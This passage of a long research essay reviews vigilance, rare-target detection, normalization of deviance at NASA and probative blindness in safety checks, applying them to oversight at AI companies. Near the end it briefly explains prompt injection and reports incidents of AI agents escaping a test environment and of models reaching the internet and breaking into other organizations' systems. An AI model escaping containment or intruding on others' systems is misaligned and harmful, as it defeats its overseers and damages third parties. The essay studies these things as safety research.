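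People can also adjust a little when the stakes rise. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Participants could earn the reward repeatedly during the experiment. Someone guarding against a catastrophe may know that a miss would be extremely harmful but never experience that harm, and this knowledge probably has a weaker effect than a payment would.

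### Two hours at a clock

People also get worse the longer they watch. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth first studied this systematically during the Second World War, after he observed that radar operators detected fewer signals over long periods of monitoring. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and had to press a key whenever it took an occasional double step. They caught fewer of the double steps after the first half-hour than during it.

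People tend to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, nuclear plant operation, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening, according to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*. It can appear even when people have a chance to correct their answers, so hasty key presses don't explain it.

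The vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects signals as a watch goes on, whereas the prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Signals in a classic vigilance task are also brief enough to miss by looking away for a moment, while a mammogram or an approval prompt stays available until someone responds. The two problems can occur together, since people on a long watch also miss more signals when signals are rare.

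For AI companies, this probably matters more to a developer who supervises an agent all afternoon than to the staff who review about 50 flagged sessions a week. Those staff also face rare dangers, but their work doesn't require them to watch continuously for hours.

### Does attention run out?

Psychologists have argued for decades over why vigilance declines. Some favor overload theories, in which watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them. Others favor underload theories, in which watching is so dull that people start to respond automatically and think about something else.

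Overload and underload theories each explain something that is hard for the other to explain. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that performance falls further when the task is more demanding, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports larger declines on tasks that tax two kinds of working memory than on tasks that tax only one. Overload explains both findings better. People also describe long watches as tiring and stressful, which early underload theories, based on low arousal, couldn't explain. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that the newer mind-wandering theories can.

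A compromise is resource-control theory, in which the supply of attention stays the same but people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that vigilance and executive control declined together, which fits this theory but doesn't show which one caused the other.

Mind-wandering may also explain part of the prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays that contained a T, the 10% group reported more mind-wandering than the 50% group. Once the researchers controlled for mind-wandering,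 prevalence added little to the prediction of who would miss targets.

Dewis and colleagues say this substantially changes how the effect is understood, but they don't claim that mind wandering explains all of it. Even that cautious claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The experimenters controlled how often the T appeared but not whose mind wandered, and people who find the task difficult may both wander more and miss more. Wandering also went with slower answers when there was no target, whereas low prevalence made those answers faster, so at least the tendency to give up early seems to need another explanation. A target that appears in one display in ten is also common compared with tail risks.

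Ego depletion is a better-known theory similar to the idea that attention is a supply that runs down. According to this theory, self-control uses up a limited resource, so people do worse on the next task that needs it, even an unrelated one. If that were true, a morning of tedious safety forms could leave an engineer less able to resist a shortcut in the afternoon.

A meta-analysis of published studies found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. But Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that a later analysis found signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect, and that the corrected estimate was close to zero. Hagger and colleagues then organized a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. They did an easy or a difficult version of a task with the letter "e", then a test that required ignoring distracting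 information. The difference between the groups was trivial and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another large test across many laboratories, published by Vohs and colleagues in 2021, also found an effect close to zero.

Defenders of ego depletion say the experiments didn't deplete anyone's self-control. In the original letter task, people first built a habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to resist it. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that the replication left out this step. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the test by Vohs and colleagues doesn't settle the question. The complaint is fair, since a weak manipulation can hide a real effect, but after two large failures the burden of proof is on the defenders.

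These failures give little reason to doubt the vigilance decrement, a fall in performance within one long task that researchers have observed many times since the 1940s. Ego depletion concerns performance on a second task after a fairly short first one. The failures do weaken the idea that the decrement comes from a general mental fuel running low, because the most famous supposed example of such a fuel has held up badly. The decrement could still come from the depletion of a more specific resource, such as working memory.

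They also count against one simple version of the worry about safety rituals. There is no good evidence that filling in a form or attending a short training session uses up vigilance that someone would otherwise have for a catastrophe later that day. The ritual may still take time, and an activity that lasts for hours may well be tiring.

### When threats become rarer and people see more of them

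Rarity sometimes makes people say "danger" more often, the opposite of the effect described so far. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. Students for whom blue dots became rarer after the first 200 started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

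Levari and colleagues found the effect under almost every condition they tried, including when they warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them to be consistent. They also found it in more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people playing ethics reviewers rejected more ambiguous proposals.

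This challenges the idea that safe periods always make people complacent. An AI company whose models rarely misbehave might start to treat smaller and smaller oddities as alarming. That could be useful if a small oddity is an early sign of something worse, but it could also fill the reviewers' week with trivial cases. The studies concern borderline items, so they don't show that people would get better at catching a danger that looks completely ordinary.

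Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between the two effects. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they learned after each dot whether they had been right, as in the classic prevalence effect, but called more dots blue when they got no feedback. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed in either case.

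Lyu and colleagues plausibly suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" a lot, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice their errors, and when targets are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so they become stricter. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern in visual search. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Without it, another 98 showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

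But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Fleck and Mitroff found that misses tripled when tools became rare, and Dewis and colleagues also found more misses, though neither study gave feedback. Lyu and colleagues mention a study of fingerprint examiners who showed the classic effect with feedback and neither effect without it. The type of task also seems to matter, and people may widen a vague category like "unethical" more readily than a definite one like "hammer".

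Reviewers at AI companies usually get lopsided feedback of a kind that none of these experiments tested. When they flag something, somebody investigates and nearly always finds it harmless. When they let something through, they usually hear nothing, whether or not it was dangerous. If the explanation from Lyu and colleagues is right, regularly learning of false alarms but not of misses should push reviewers towards saying "safe". This is only a prediction, since Lyu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how intermittent feedback affects people's judgments.

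## Does a long run of clean checks make catastrophe look unlikely?

A reviewer who rarely hears back after an approval builds up a record in which nothing seems to go wrong, and so does a company that releases one model after another without a disaster. These records are evidence of safety but very weak evidence about rare failures, and experiments suggest that people often give them too much weight.

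### What 300 clean tests rule out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, the tasks are independent, and a test never misses a failure. The chance that *n* tests in a row come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, *n* clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

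| Clean tests in a row | Failure rates they exclude | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 failure stays hidden | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 failure stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 300 | above 1% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% | 37% | 99% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 5% | 97% |

A company could run 3,000 clean tests on a model and still know almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks, it would fail this way about 100 times.

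The same arithmetic shows how much a clean record should change someone's mind. Suppose a safety team thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 tasks or one in 100,000. After 100 clean tests, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 48%. After 3,000, it should fall to about 5%. It's reasonable to become more confident as clean results accumulate, but a team that felt much safer after the first hundred would be overreacting.

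All of this assumes that the test catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction *h*, the bound rises to 3/(*nh*). Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers with the same catch rate let 300 actions through without objecting, we could rule out only danger rates above about 7%. Repeating a test that cannot detect the problem provides no evidence that the problem is absent. The tests must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test.

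The bound no longer holds when the system or its use changes, because it describes only the process that produced the results. A weak model may pass every test on biological weapons because it doesn't know enough to help anyone, but its successor may know enough. A model that behaved well as a chatbot may behave differently once it can run commands on a computer. The old results might still apply, for example if both models have the same safeguards and those safeguards prevented the failures. Showing that they do requires an argument about how the models work, no matter how many tests came back clean.

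### Learning the odds from experience

People seem to treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience than when they read about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 students pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, each of which drew an outcome at random, and could click them as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money.

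In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned them by clicking. Choices in the other problems differed in the same direction, as if people gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned from experience.

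Much of the difference came from how little the students sampled. They typically clicked about 15 times, or about seven per button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This is partly because small samples tend to underrepresent rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some event, 392 of them will see it once or never, and only 323 will see it more than twice. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did.

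The students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is seldom among the most recent draws, so this habit would lead people to underweight it even after a large sample.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is a psychological bias. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Barron and Ursino write that Fox and Hadar (2006) attributed the gap to sampling error, since someone who never saw the loss has no reason to fear it. Barron and Ursino argue that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The distinction affects the remedy more than the danger. If sampling error is the whole problem, giving people the true odds should fix it. But if people also discount what they haven't seen lately, that may not be enough.

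Unlike these students, staff at AI companies have read a great deal about catastrophes, which might make them overestimate the danger, at least at first. But experience can apparently outweigh even knowledge of the odds. In other experiments, people knew the odds and at first preferred a sure loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they switched to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. This is worrying because a good description of a tail risk may also lose its force over years of uneventful work. The events in these experiments were far more common than a catastrophe, though, and the students stood to lose only cents.

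Experience can also be a better guide than a risk statistic. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read this figure may worry more than doctors who have vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. The doctors' calm could lead them to the right decision, because the vaccine prevents serious diseases. So a difference in worry between insiders and outsiders doesn't by itself show which group is wrong.

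### Near misses that look like successes

Some records look clean only because of luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organizations fail to learn from near misses because managers judge them as successes. A near miss should worry managers, because it reveals a way the system can fail. But it has the same outcome as an ordinary success, so managers who look mainly at outcomes will treat the two alike.

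The effect also appears in decisions about natural disasters. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people told about earlier near misses were less inclined to protect themselves. If a storm missed a house only because it turned at the last moment, the owner has learned little about whether the house could survive a direct hit.

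A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as one that almost happened. So repeated near misses don't have to cause complacency. Much depends on how people describe the event afterwards, which an incident report or a review meeting can influence. However, these findings concern individuals' decisions about a described hazard, and what an organization learns also depends on its schedules, hierarchies and procedures.

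### Reviews before the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. At first, the accepted explanation was that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

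In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records to show that the actions a presidential commission had identified as violations had followed NASA's rules. Pressure to launch mattered a great deal, but she attributed the disaster to "mistake, not misconduct." She coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage they had originally not expected at all.

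In 1981, a shuttle flight returned with damage to an O-ring. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, analyzed the damage and found it acceptable. They thought they had fixed the cause, and the next flight came back without a problem. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, considers this first acceptance the critical decision because later decisions built on its analysis.

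After that, the engineers handled each new case of damage in much the same way. They first treated it as an increased risk, then ran tests, found what looked like a local cause, and concluded that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. Because they measured each case against damage they had already accepted, they kept accepting more. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of erosion on 14 of the 24 missions before *Challenger*, including nine of the last ten. Only five of the first 14 missions showed such signs, so the early damage could plausibly have looked random. Eventually the second O-rings, meant as backups, showed erosion too.

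Before every flight, NASA put the boosters through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, in which people with different expertise were supposed to attack the engineers' analysis. About 150 people took part in the review that Marshall's director led. The reviews led to many small repairs but rarely delayed a launch for a technical reason. When a review found a problem, the engineers fixed it before the next level, so they had more support for their original judgment each time. In Vaughan's account, the reviews strengthened the engineers' mistaken belief that the risk was acceptable.

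On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places held a two-hour teleconference about the cold. The forecast was about −1°C, far colder than at any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below about 12°C (53°F), the temperature of the coldest previous flight, which had also suffered the worst O-ring damage. The company had never before recommended against a launch. But the engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted the limit they proposed. Managers at Marshall angrily challenged the analysis. They would have had to defend it to their superiors, and the new limit would have delayed many later flights.

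Thiokol then left the call for a private discussion. Four of its managers, without the engineers, reversed the recommendation and came back to support the launch. When Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah still objected, but the people in the other two places couldn't see them and didn't know this. The engineers didn't know that some of those people had been preparing to cancel the launch. Everyone followed the usual rules for a launch decision, which Vaughan argues were wrong for such an unusual situation.

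This differs from habituation. The engineers noticed the damage, recorded it and spent years studying it, but repetition changed what they thought it meant. Sedlar and colleagues quote one of the managers responsible for the boosters, who later said there had been "no significant difference in risk from previous launches."

The manager's reasoning fails even on generous assumptions. A run of 24 safe flights excludes only disaster rates above about 12% per flight, which is far more risk than any airline passenger would accept. The cold also made the earlier flights a poor guide to this one. The engineers also relied on tests that supported the backup seal, but those tests did not establish that the seals would work at −1°C. NASA normally required proof that a part was safe, but that night it in effect required proof that the seals were dangerous, and Thiokol's engineers lacked the data to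 show that they would fail.

NASA made many changes after the accident, but a similar pattern preceded the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Sedlar and colleagues report that insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and that NASA moved the problem to a lower category a few months before the disaster. They also describe a 2013 analysis by Dillon and others, which found that the number of anomalies reported by crews and engineers declined in the years before both disasters. Dillon's group thinks staff had stopped regarding some problems as anomalies. Successful repairs could also explain some of the decline, although the foam and O-ring problems had clearly not been fixed.

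### Thirty-three papers on drift

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that applied Vaughan's idea to transport, health care, energy and other high-risk work. The papers commonly linked the normalization of deviance to production pressure, organizational culture and a lack of bad consequences. One described train drivers who passed so many caution signals that on some journeys they never saw a clear one. Another reported that experienced pilots had grown used to bad weather and took more risks than less experienced pilots.

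Barkett and colleagues cite this review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector it examined, but the review doesn't support a claim that strong. Sedlar and colleagues say that most of the literature is conceptual, that at least 21 of the papers relied on secondary data, and that one person did all the coding. They describe their model of how drift works as preliminary and untested. They also found differences between industries, with eight of nine papers on energy and process industries discussing people becoming used to risk, compared with only three of 14 on health care.

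The search method is also a problem, because Sedlar and colleagues looked for papers that used terms such as "normalization of deviance" or "risk normalization." A researcher who found that a hospital's staff kept to their standards would have had little reason to use such terms. The review is therefore good evidence that experts in many fields find the idea useful, but much weaker evidence about how often drift happens.

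### From shuttles to language models

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, particularly to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. The system may then follow them, for example by sending private data to the attacker. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison quotes Rehberger's argument that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions and gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time." Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for strong security.

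The 3/*n* bound assumes that failures arrive at random, but an attacker can wait until an agent has access to something worth stealing. A year without a major attack may show only that the agents weren't yet worth attacking. Willison had worried for some time that people might not care about prompt injection as long as no attack had caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

It's less clear that companies drop human oversight mainly because nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic replaced many approval prompts with a classifier after a test in which the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did. That decision could still be a mistake, since the test covered only some kinds of danger, but the company had new evidence for it. To show normalization, Rehberger would need cases where a company relaxed a safeguard and its only evidence was a period without incidents.

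Barkett and colleagues give the more developed version of the argument. They identify four mechanisms behind drift and find signs of each in AI companies. The first is production pressure, which at NASA came from a launch schedule and in AI comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China. They argue that this pressure has shifted the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. A second is false assurance from prior success, in which a company treats a model's benchmark scores and uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Each uneventful release then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even though that model is more capable.

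Another mechanism is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labor keeps a warning from the people who could act on it. Thiokol's private discussion hid the engineers' objections in this way. At an AI company, a testing team may document a problem but have no power over the release. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and two of the planes later crashed. AI companies similarly write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies, and the expertise needed to check that work is concentrated inside the companies.

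A long run of clean checks is valid evidence against high failure rates, but not strong evidence against low ones. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the step from an absence of disaster to safety "a logically invalid inference." They do acknowledge some important differences between AI companies and their historical cases, including that people at AI companies have thought and written about these risks much more than people at NASA or Boeing had. But they doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same.

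They point to resignations by safety researchers, revisions of safety policies, and models that pass their tests and then misbehave in use. This evidence is consistent with drift, but they write that "consistency is not proof," because it also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. A serious incident, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, shows that a safeguard failed, but it can't by itself show whether the company had relaxed its standards beforehand.

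Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could help distinguish learning from drift. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting. Under drift, the wording should also grow more permissive over time. Many of the policies and their revision histories are public, so researchers could start now.

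The test would be hard to apply. Anthropic's switch to less frequent evaluations, for example, made its policy more permissive, but the company said it was protecting the quality of the tests. A researcher could call the change drift because of its direction, or learning if they accept the explanation. A rival's new model is also both a competitive event and information about what models can do. With only a handful of revisions per company, a few ambiguous cases could decide the result. It would help if researchers judged the content of each change without knowing its date, and only then compared it with what had happened in the industry.

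### Organizations that drifted safely

A skeptic could accept everything in Vaughan's account and still doubt that drift predicts disaster. Investigators look for relaxed standards after an accident. Hardly anyone looks for them at organizations where nothing went wrong, so nobody knows how many drifted for decades without harm.

If 900 of 1,000 organizations have relaxed a safety standard, and relaxing it makes no difference, investigators will still find this drift in about nine of every ten disasters. To learn whether drift is dangerous, researchers would have to compare the disaster rate among the 900 with the rate among the other 100. The case studies don't allow this comparison because they start from the disasters, as Barkett and colleagues partly concede.

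Many departures from a standard also seem to be harmless or even useful. According to one paper in the review by Sedlar and colleagues, shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious accidents. Some procedures are too strict or badly designed, and people who work around them may be correcting a mistake. If a company suspected drift every time it relaxed a safety standard, it would end up keeping useless ones.

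In later work, Vaughan partly answered the objection by comparing NASA with an organization that stayed safe, US air traffic control. It was also short of money and ran to tight deadlines, and its controllers regularly adapted national procedures to local conditions. After Boston's radar controllers moved into a large new control room in 2004, they could no longer hear one another properly, and supervisors couldn't reach them quickly enough. Controllers and managers argued about these problems and then redesigned the room, and such improvisation helped keep the system safe.

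Vaughan credits the controllers' open disagreement and their legal right to a say in new technology. But controllers also find out within minutes whether a change is causing trouble, whereas NASA's engineers could inspect an O-ring only after the shuttle returned. Guarding against an AI catastrophe is much more like NASA's situation in this respect, or worse, because there may be no equivalent of a worn O-ring to inspect. The two organizations also differ in so many ways that we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered, and Vaughan chose both already knowing how they had turned out.

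The objection weakens the claim about clean records much less, because that claim rests on arithmetic and on experiments that compared groups facing the same risks, rather than on hindsight about disasters. People can trust a quiet period too much whether or not their organization ever has an accident. The further prediction, that an AI company with relaxed standards is probably heading for a catastrophe, remains unsupported.

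Researchers could avoid hindsight bias by starting now to record each time an AI company relaxes a standard, along with the evidence the company had, before anyone knows the outcome. They could eventually use these records to estimate how often companies relax standards without good reason. Unless some of the companies had a catastrophe, though, researchers couldn't measure how often relaxing standards leads to one. They would have to settle for counting smaller failures, such as safeguards that stop working or incidents that staff discover late.

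## Can a safety check give confidence without knowledge?

A clean record is weak evidence about rare failures even when every check works as intended. Some checks are worse, because they would give the same reassuring result whether or not the danger was there. The safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) named this problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* and looked for it in the run-up to four accidents. They call an activity probatively blind if the confidence it gives people is "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems." Such an activity can mislead people even when everyone involved is attentive and well-intentioned.

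### Ensurance, assessment and assurance

Rae and Alexander distinguish three roles a safety activity can play. What they call ensurance makes a system safer directly, for example when engineers add a backup that works differently from the original part. Assessment improves knowledge of the risk, as when analysts calculate how often a part will fail. Assurance demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the other two, such as customers and senior managers.

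One activity can serve more than one of these purposes, and assessment and assurance are especially easy to confuse. A team can gather a great deal of evidence that a system is safe without looking hard for evidence that it isn't. Yet regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger.

Only an activity that people expect to learn from can be probatively blind. An emergency drill could be, if managers treat a smooth performance as proof that staff are ready for a real emergency. The term doesn't apply to a safety poster, since nobody thinks a poster measures anything.

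### Two questions about any check

A practical way to test a safety check is to ask whether it would have revealed the danger if the danger were present, and whether anyone would then have changed their mind.

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a dangerous system passes divided by the chance that a safe one does. Suppose 95% of dangerous systems pass a check, and so do 99% of safe ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the odds of danger were 1 to 99 before the check, a pass changes them to about 1 to 103. The probability of danger falls from 1% to about 0.96%, so anyone who feels noticeably safer afterwards is making a mistake.

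The table shows the same calculation for better checks. In each case, the odds of danger start at 1 to 99, and 99% of safe systems pass.

| Dangerous systems that pass | Odds of danger after a pass | Odds of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 to 103 | 1 to 20 |
| 50% | 1 to 196 | 1 to 2 |
| 10% | 1 to 980 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 9,801 | 1 to 1 |

Even the poor check in the top row is informative when a system fails it, because the odds of danger become about five times as high. A company could sensibly keep running such a check, investigate every failure and give almost no weight to the passes. It would be a mistake to report the passes as evidence of safety.

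The second part of the test matters just as much. Suppose the team uses the check that only 10% of dangerous systems pass, but finds a reason to dismiss nine out of every ten failures. Of 100 dangerous systems, ten pass and the team clears another 81, for a total of 91. It also clears 99.9% of the safe ones. If the odds that a system is dangerous start at 1 to 99, a verdict of "safe" from this team lowers them only to about 1 to 109. Dismissing failures makes the good check nearly as uninformative as the poor one.

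### Batteries, cement, foam and foil

Rae and Alexander listed the safety activities that official reports and other documents mentioned in connection with each accident. They counted an activity as probatively blind if it concerned a direct cause of the accident and the organization had carried it out, had expected to learn something from it and had not changed its beliefs afterwards. They classified activities that met all but one of these conditions as something else. For instance, they used the category "neither blind nor safe" when people recognized the danger but then failed to deal with it.

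One case was the Boeing 787, which had two serious battery failures in January 2013. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through one cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to the others, and concluded that it would not. But the company had properly documented only one such test, which used a development unit and did not reach the battery's maximum operating temperature. It also scanned every finished battery for defects, but the scans' resolution was too low to show them.

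The supplier Thales based its risk analysis on GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing built on Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. None of the later reviewers uncovered the faulty assumption about the cells, although the process looked like several layers of checking. According to the resulting assessment, a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures occurred within the first 52,000 hours. If the assessment had been right, the chance of even one failure by then would have been less than about 1 in 190,000.

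On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the test revealed the danger, but the crew didn't believe the result. Before the explosion that killed 11 people in 2010, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. The pressure should have stayed down, but it rose. The crew attributed this to a "bladder effect," in which fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, and tried a different version of the test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, and they counted this as a pass, although the drill pipe was still at high pressure. People had similarly blamed the laboratory tests of the cement when the first three found it unstable.

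Rae and Alexander found both problems at NASA before the loss of *Columbia*. A review before an earlier flight gave a 99% probability that one part of the fuel tank would shed no foam. The calculation left out several known cases of foam loss and counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights without any. Investigators later estimated the chance of foam loss at 10%. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers modeled the foam strike with a tool that predicted dangerous damage, but they decided that the tool overestimated the damage. They were still uneasy about that conclusion, but much of their uncertainty was missing from the analysis by the time it reached the mission's managers.

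The last case is an Australian government program that subsidized home insulation in 2009, during which four installers died. Industry representatives had told officials early on about deaths in New Zealand involving the same kind of foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops and hired outside consultants, but the resulting risk register left out workplace safety and training. The consultants and the department each later maintained that the other had supplied the expertise on the risks. The officials seem to have finished the exercise less aware of the danger than when they started.

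From these cases, Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness. Staff may already believe strongly that the system is safe, care more about compliance than about risk, or think of success as finding no problems. Their managers may want certainty. The analysts may lack the necessary skills or work too far from the people who design and run the system. It may also be too late or too expensive to fix anything they find.

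Rae and Alexander present these as cautious hypotheses, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that. They chose accidents to which mistaken beliefs had contributed heavily, and they assumed that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so their method could mistake deliberate negligence for blindness. They also think the seven conditions exist in many organizations, perhaps most, so the conditions are of little use in predicting which organization will have a disaster. Rae later became more critical of this kind of evidence. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) call accidents the "most interesting and least useful" things for safety researchers to investigate.

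Unchanged beliefs can be a sign of blindness after an accident, because the danger was certainly there. They are a poor sign where nothing has gone wrong, because a good check of a safe system also leaves beliefs roughly where they were. Rae and Alexander propose to study ordinary work by asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or an operation. A low number would be as ambiguous as a system card that reports nothing alarming, unless researchers also planted known faults.

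### The Nimrod safety case

Many industries assure safety mainly through a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The best-known criticism of a safety case followed the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod type had already been flying for decades when a safety case was prepared for it, shortly before the crash.

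The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the team that produced the safety case began by believing that the Nimrod was safe. Rae and Alexander recount that the team saw the work as a chance to document the organization's existing confidence. In hindsight, the team missed an opportunity to assess the risks of an aging and extensively modified aircraft. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases." Rae and Alexander think this ignored the confusion that a new name would cause, but they agree that the stated purpose of an exercise affects what people look for.

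The Nimrod doesn't show that safety cases are generally useless, but Rae and colleagues found almost no research on whether they make systems safer, even though aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries use them.

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader argument about auditing in general, including in finance and public services, in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine an organization's systems for controlling it. The organization responds by producing records that are easy to audit. An audit can then become a ritual that comforts everyone involved but reveals little about the work. This resembles the confusion between safety work and the safety of work.

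The audits in Australia's insulation program are a good example of a safety check that could give confidence without knowledge. In the program's first phase, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of the installations. They were looking for fraud and mostly checked paperwork, which could be perfect even if the installer had stapled metal-backed foil over a live cable.

### What assurance is good for

Someone could accept these criticisms and still want companies to write safety cases. A person who signs a written argument can later be held to it, and outsiders can point to the exact step they think is wrong. Rae and Alexander themselves consider it normal and necessary for one activity to both assess and demonstrate safety. They add that preparing a demonstration can expose faults. An engineer who tries to prove formally that a design meets its requirements may find a bug in the design or an ambiguity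 in the requirements.

Anthropic found the last of the four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet and broken into other organizations' systems in a similar way. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found only the other three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on AI agents because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August 2026, staff began to assemble transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. The scan of 481 million transcripts was done later and found no others as severe.

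Outside reviewers can also make a company revise its argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected the company to update the public version. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." The company also disclosed unflattering facts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another critical commentary, lists a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring. If the reports were purely a ritual, we would expect fewer such changes and admissions.

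However, outsiders can't hold a company to evidence they can't see. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have no way to choose between them.

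### Would Anthropic's methods have found a higher risk?

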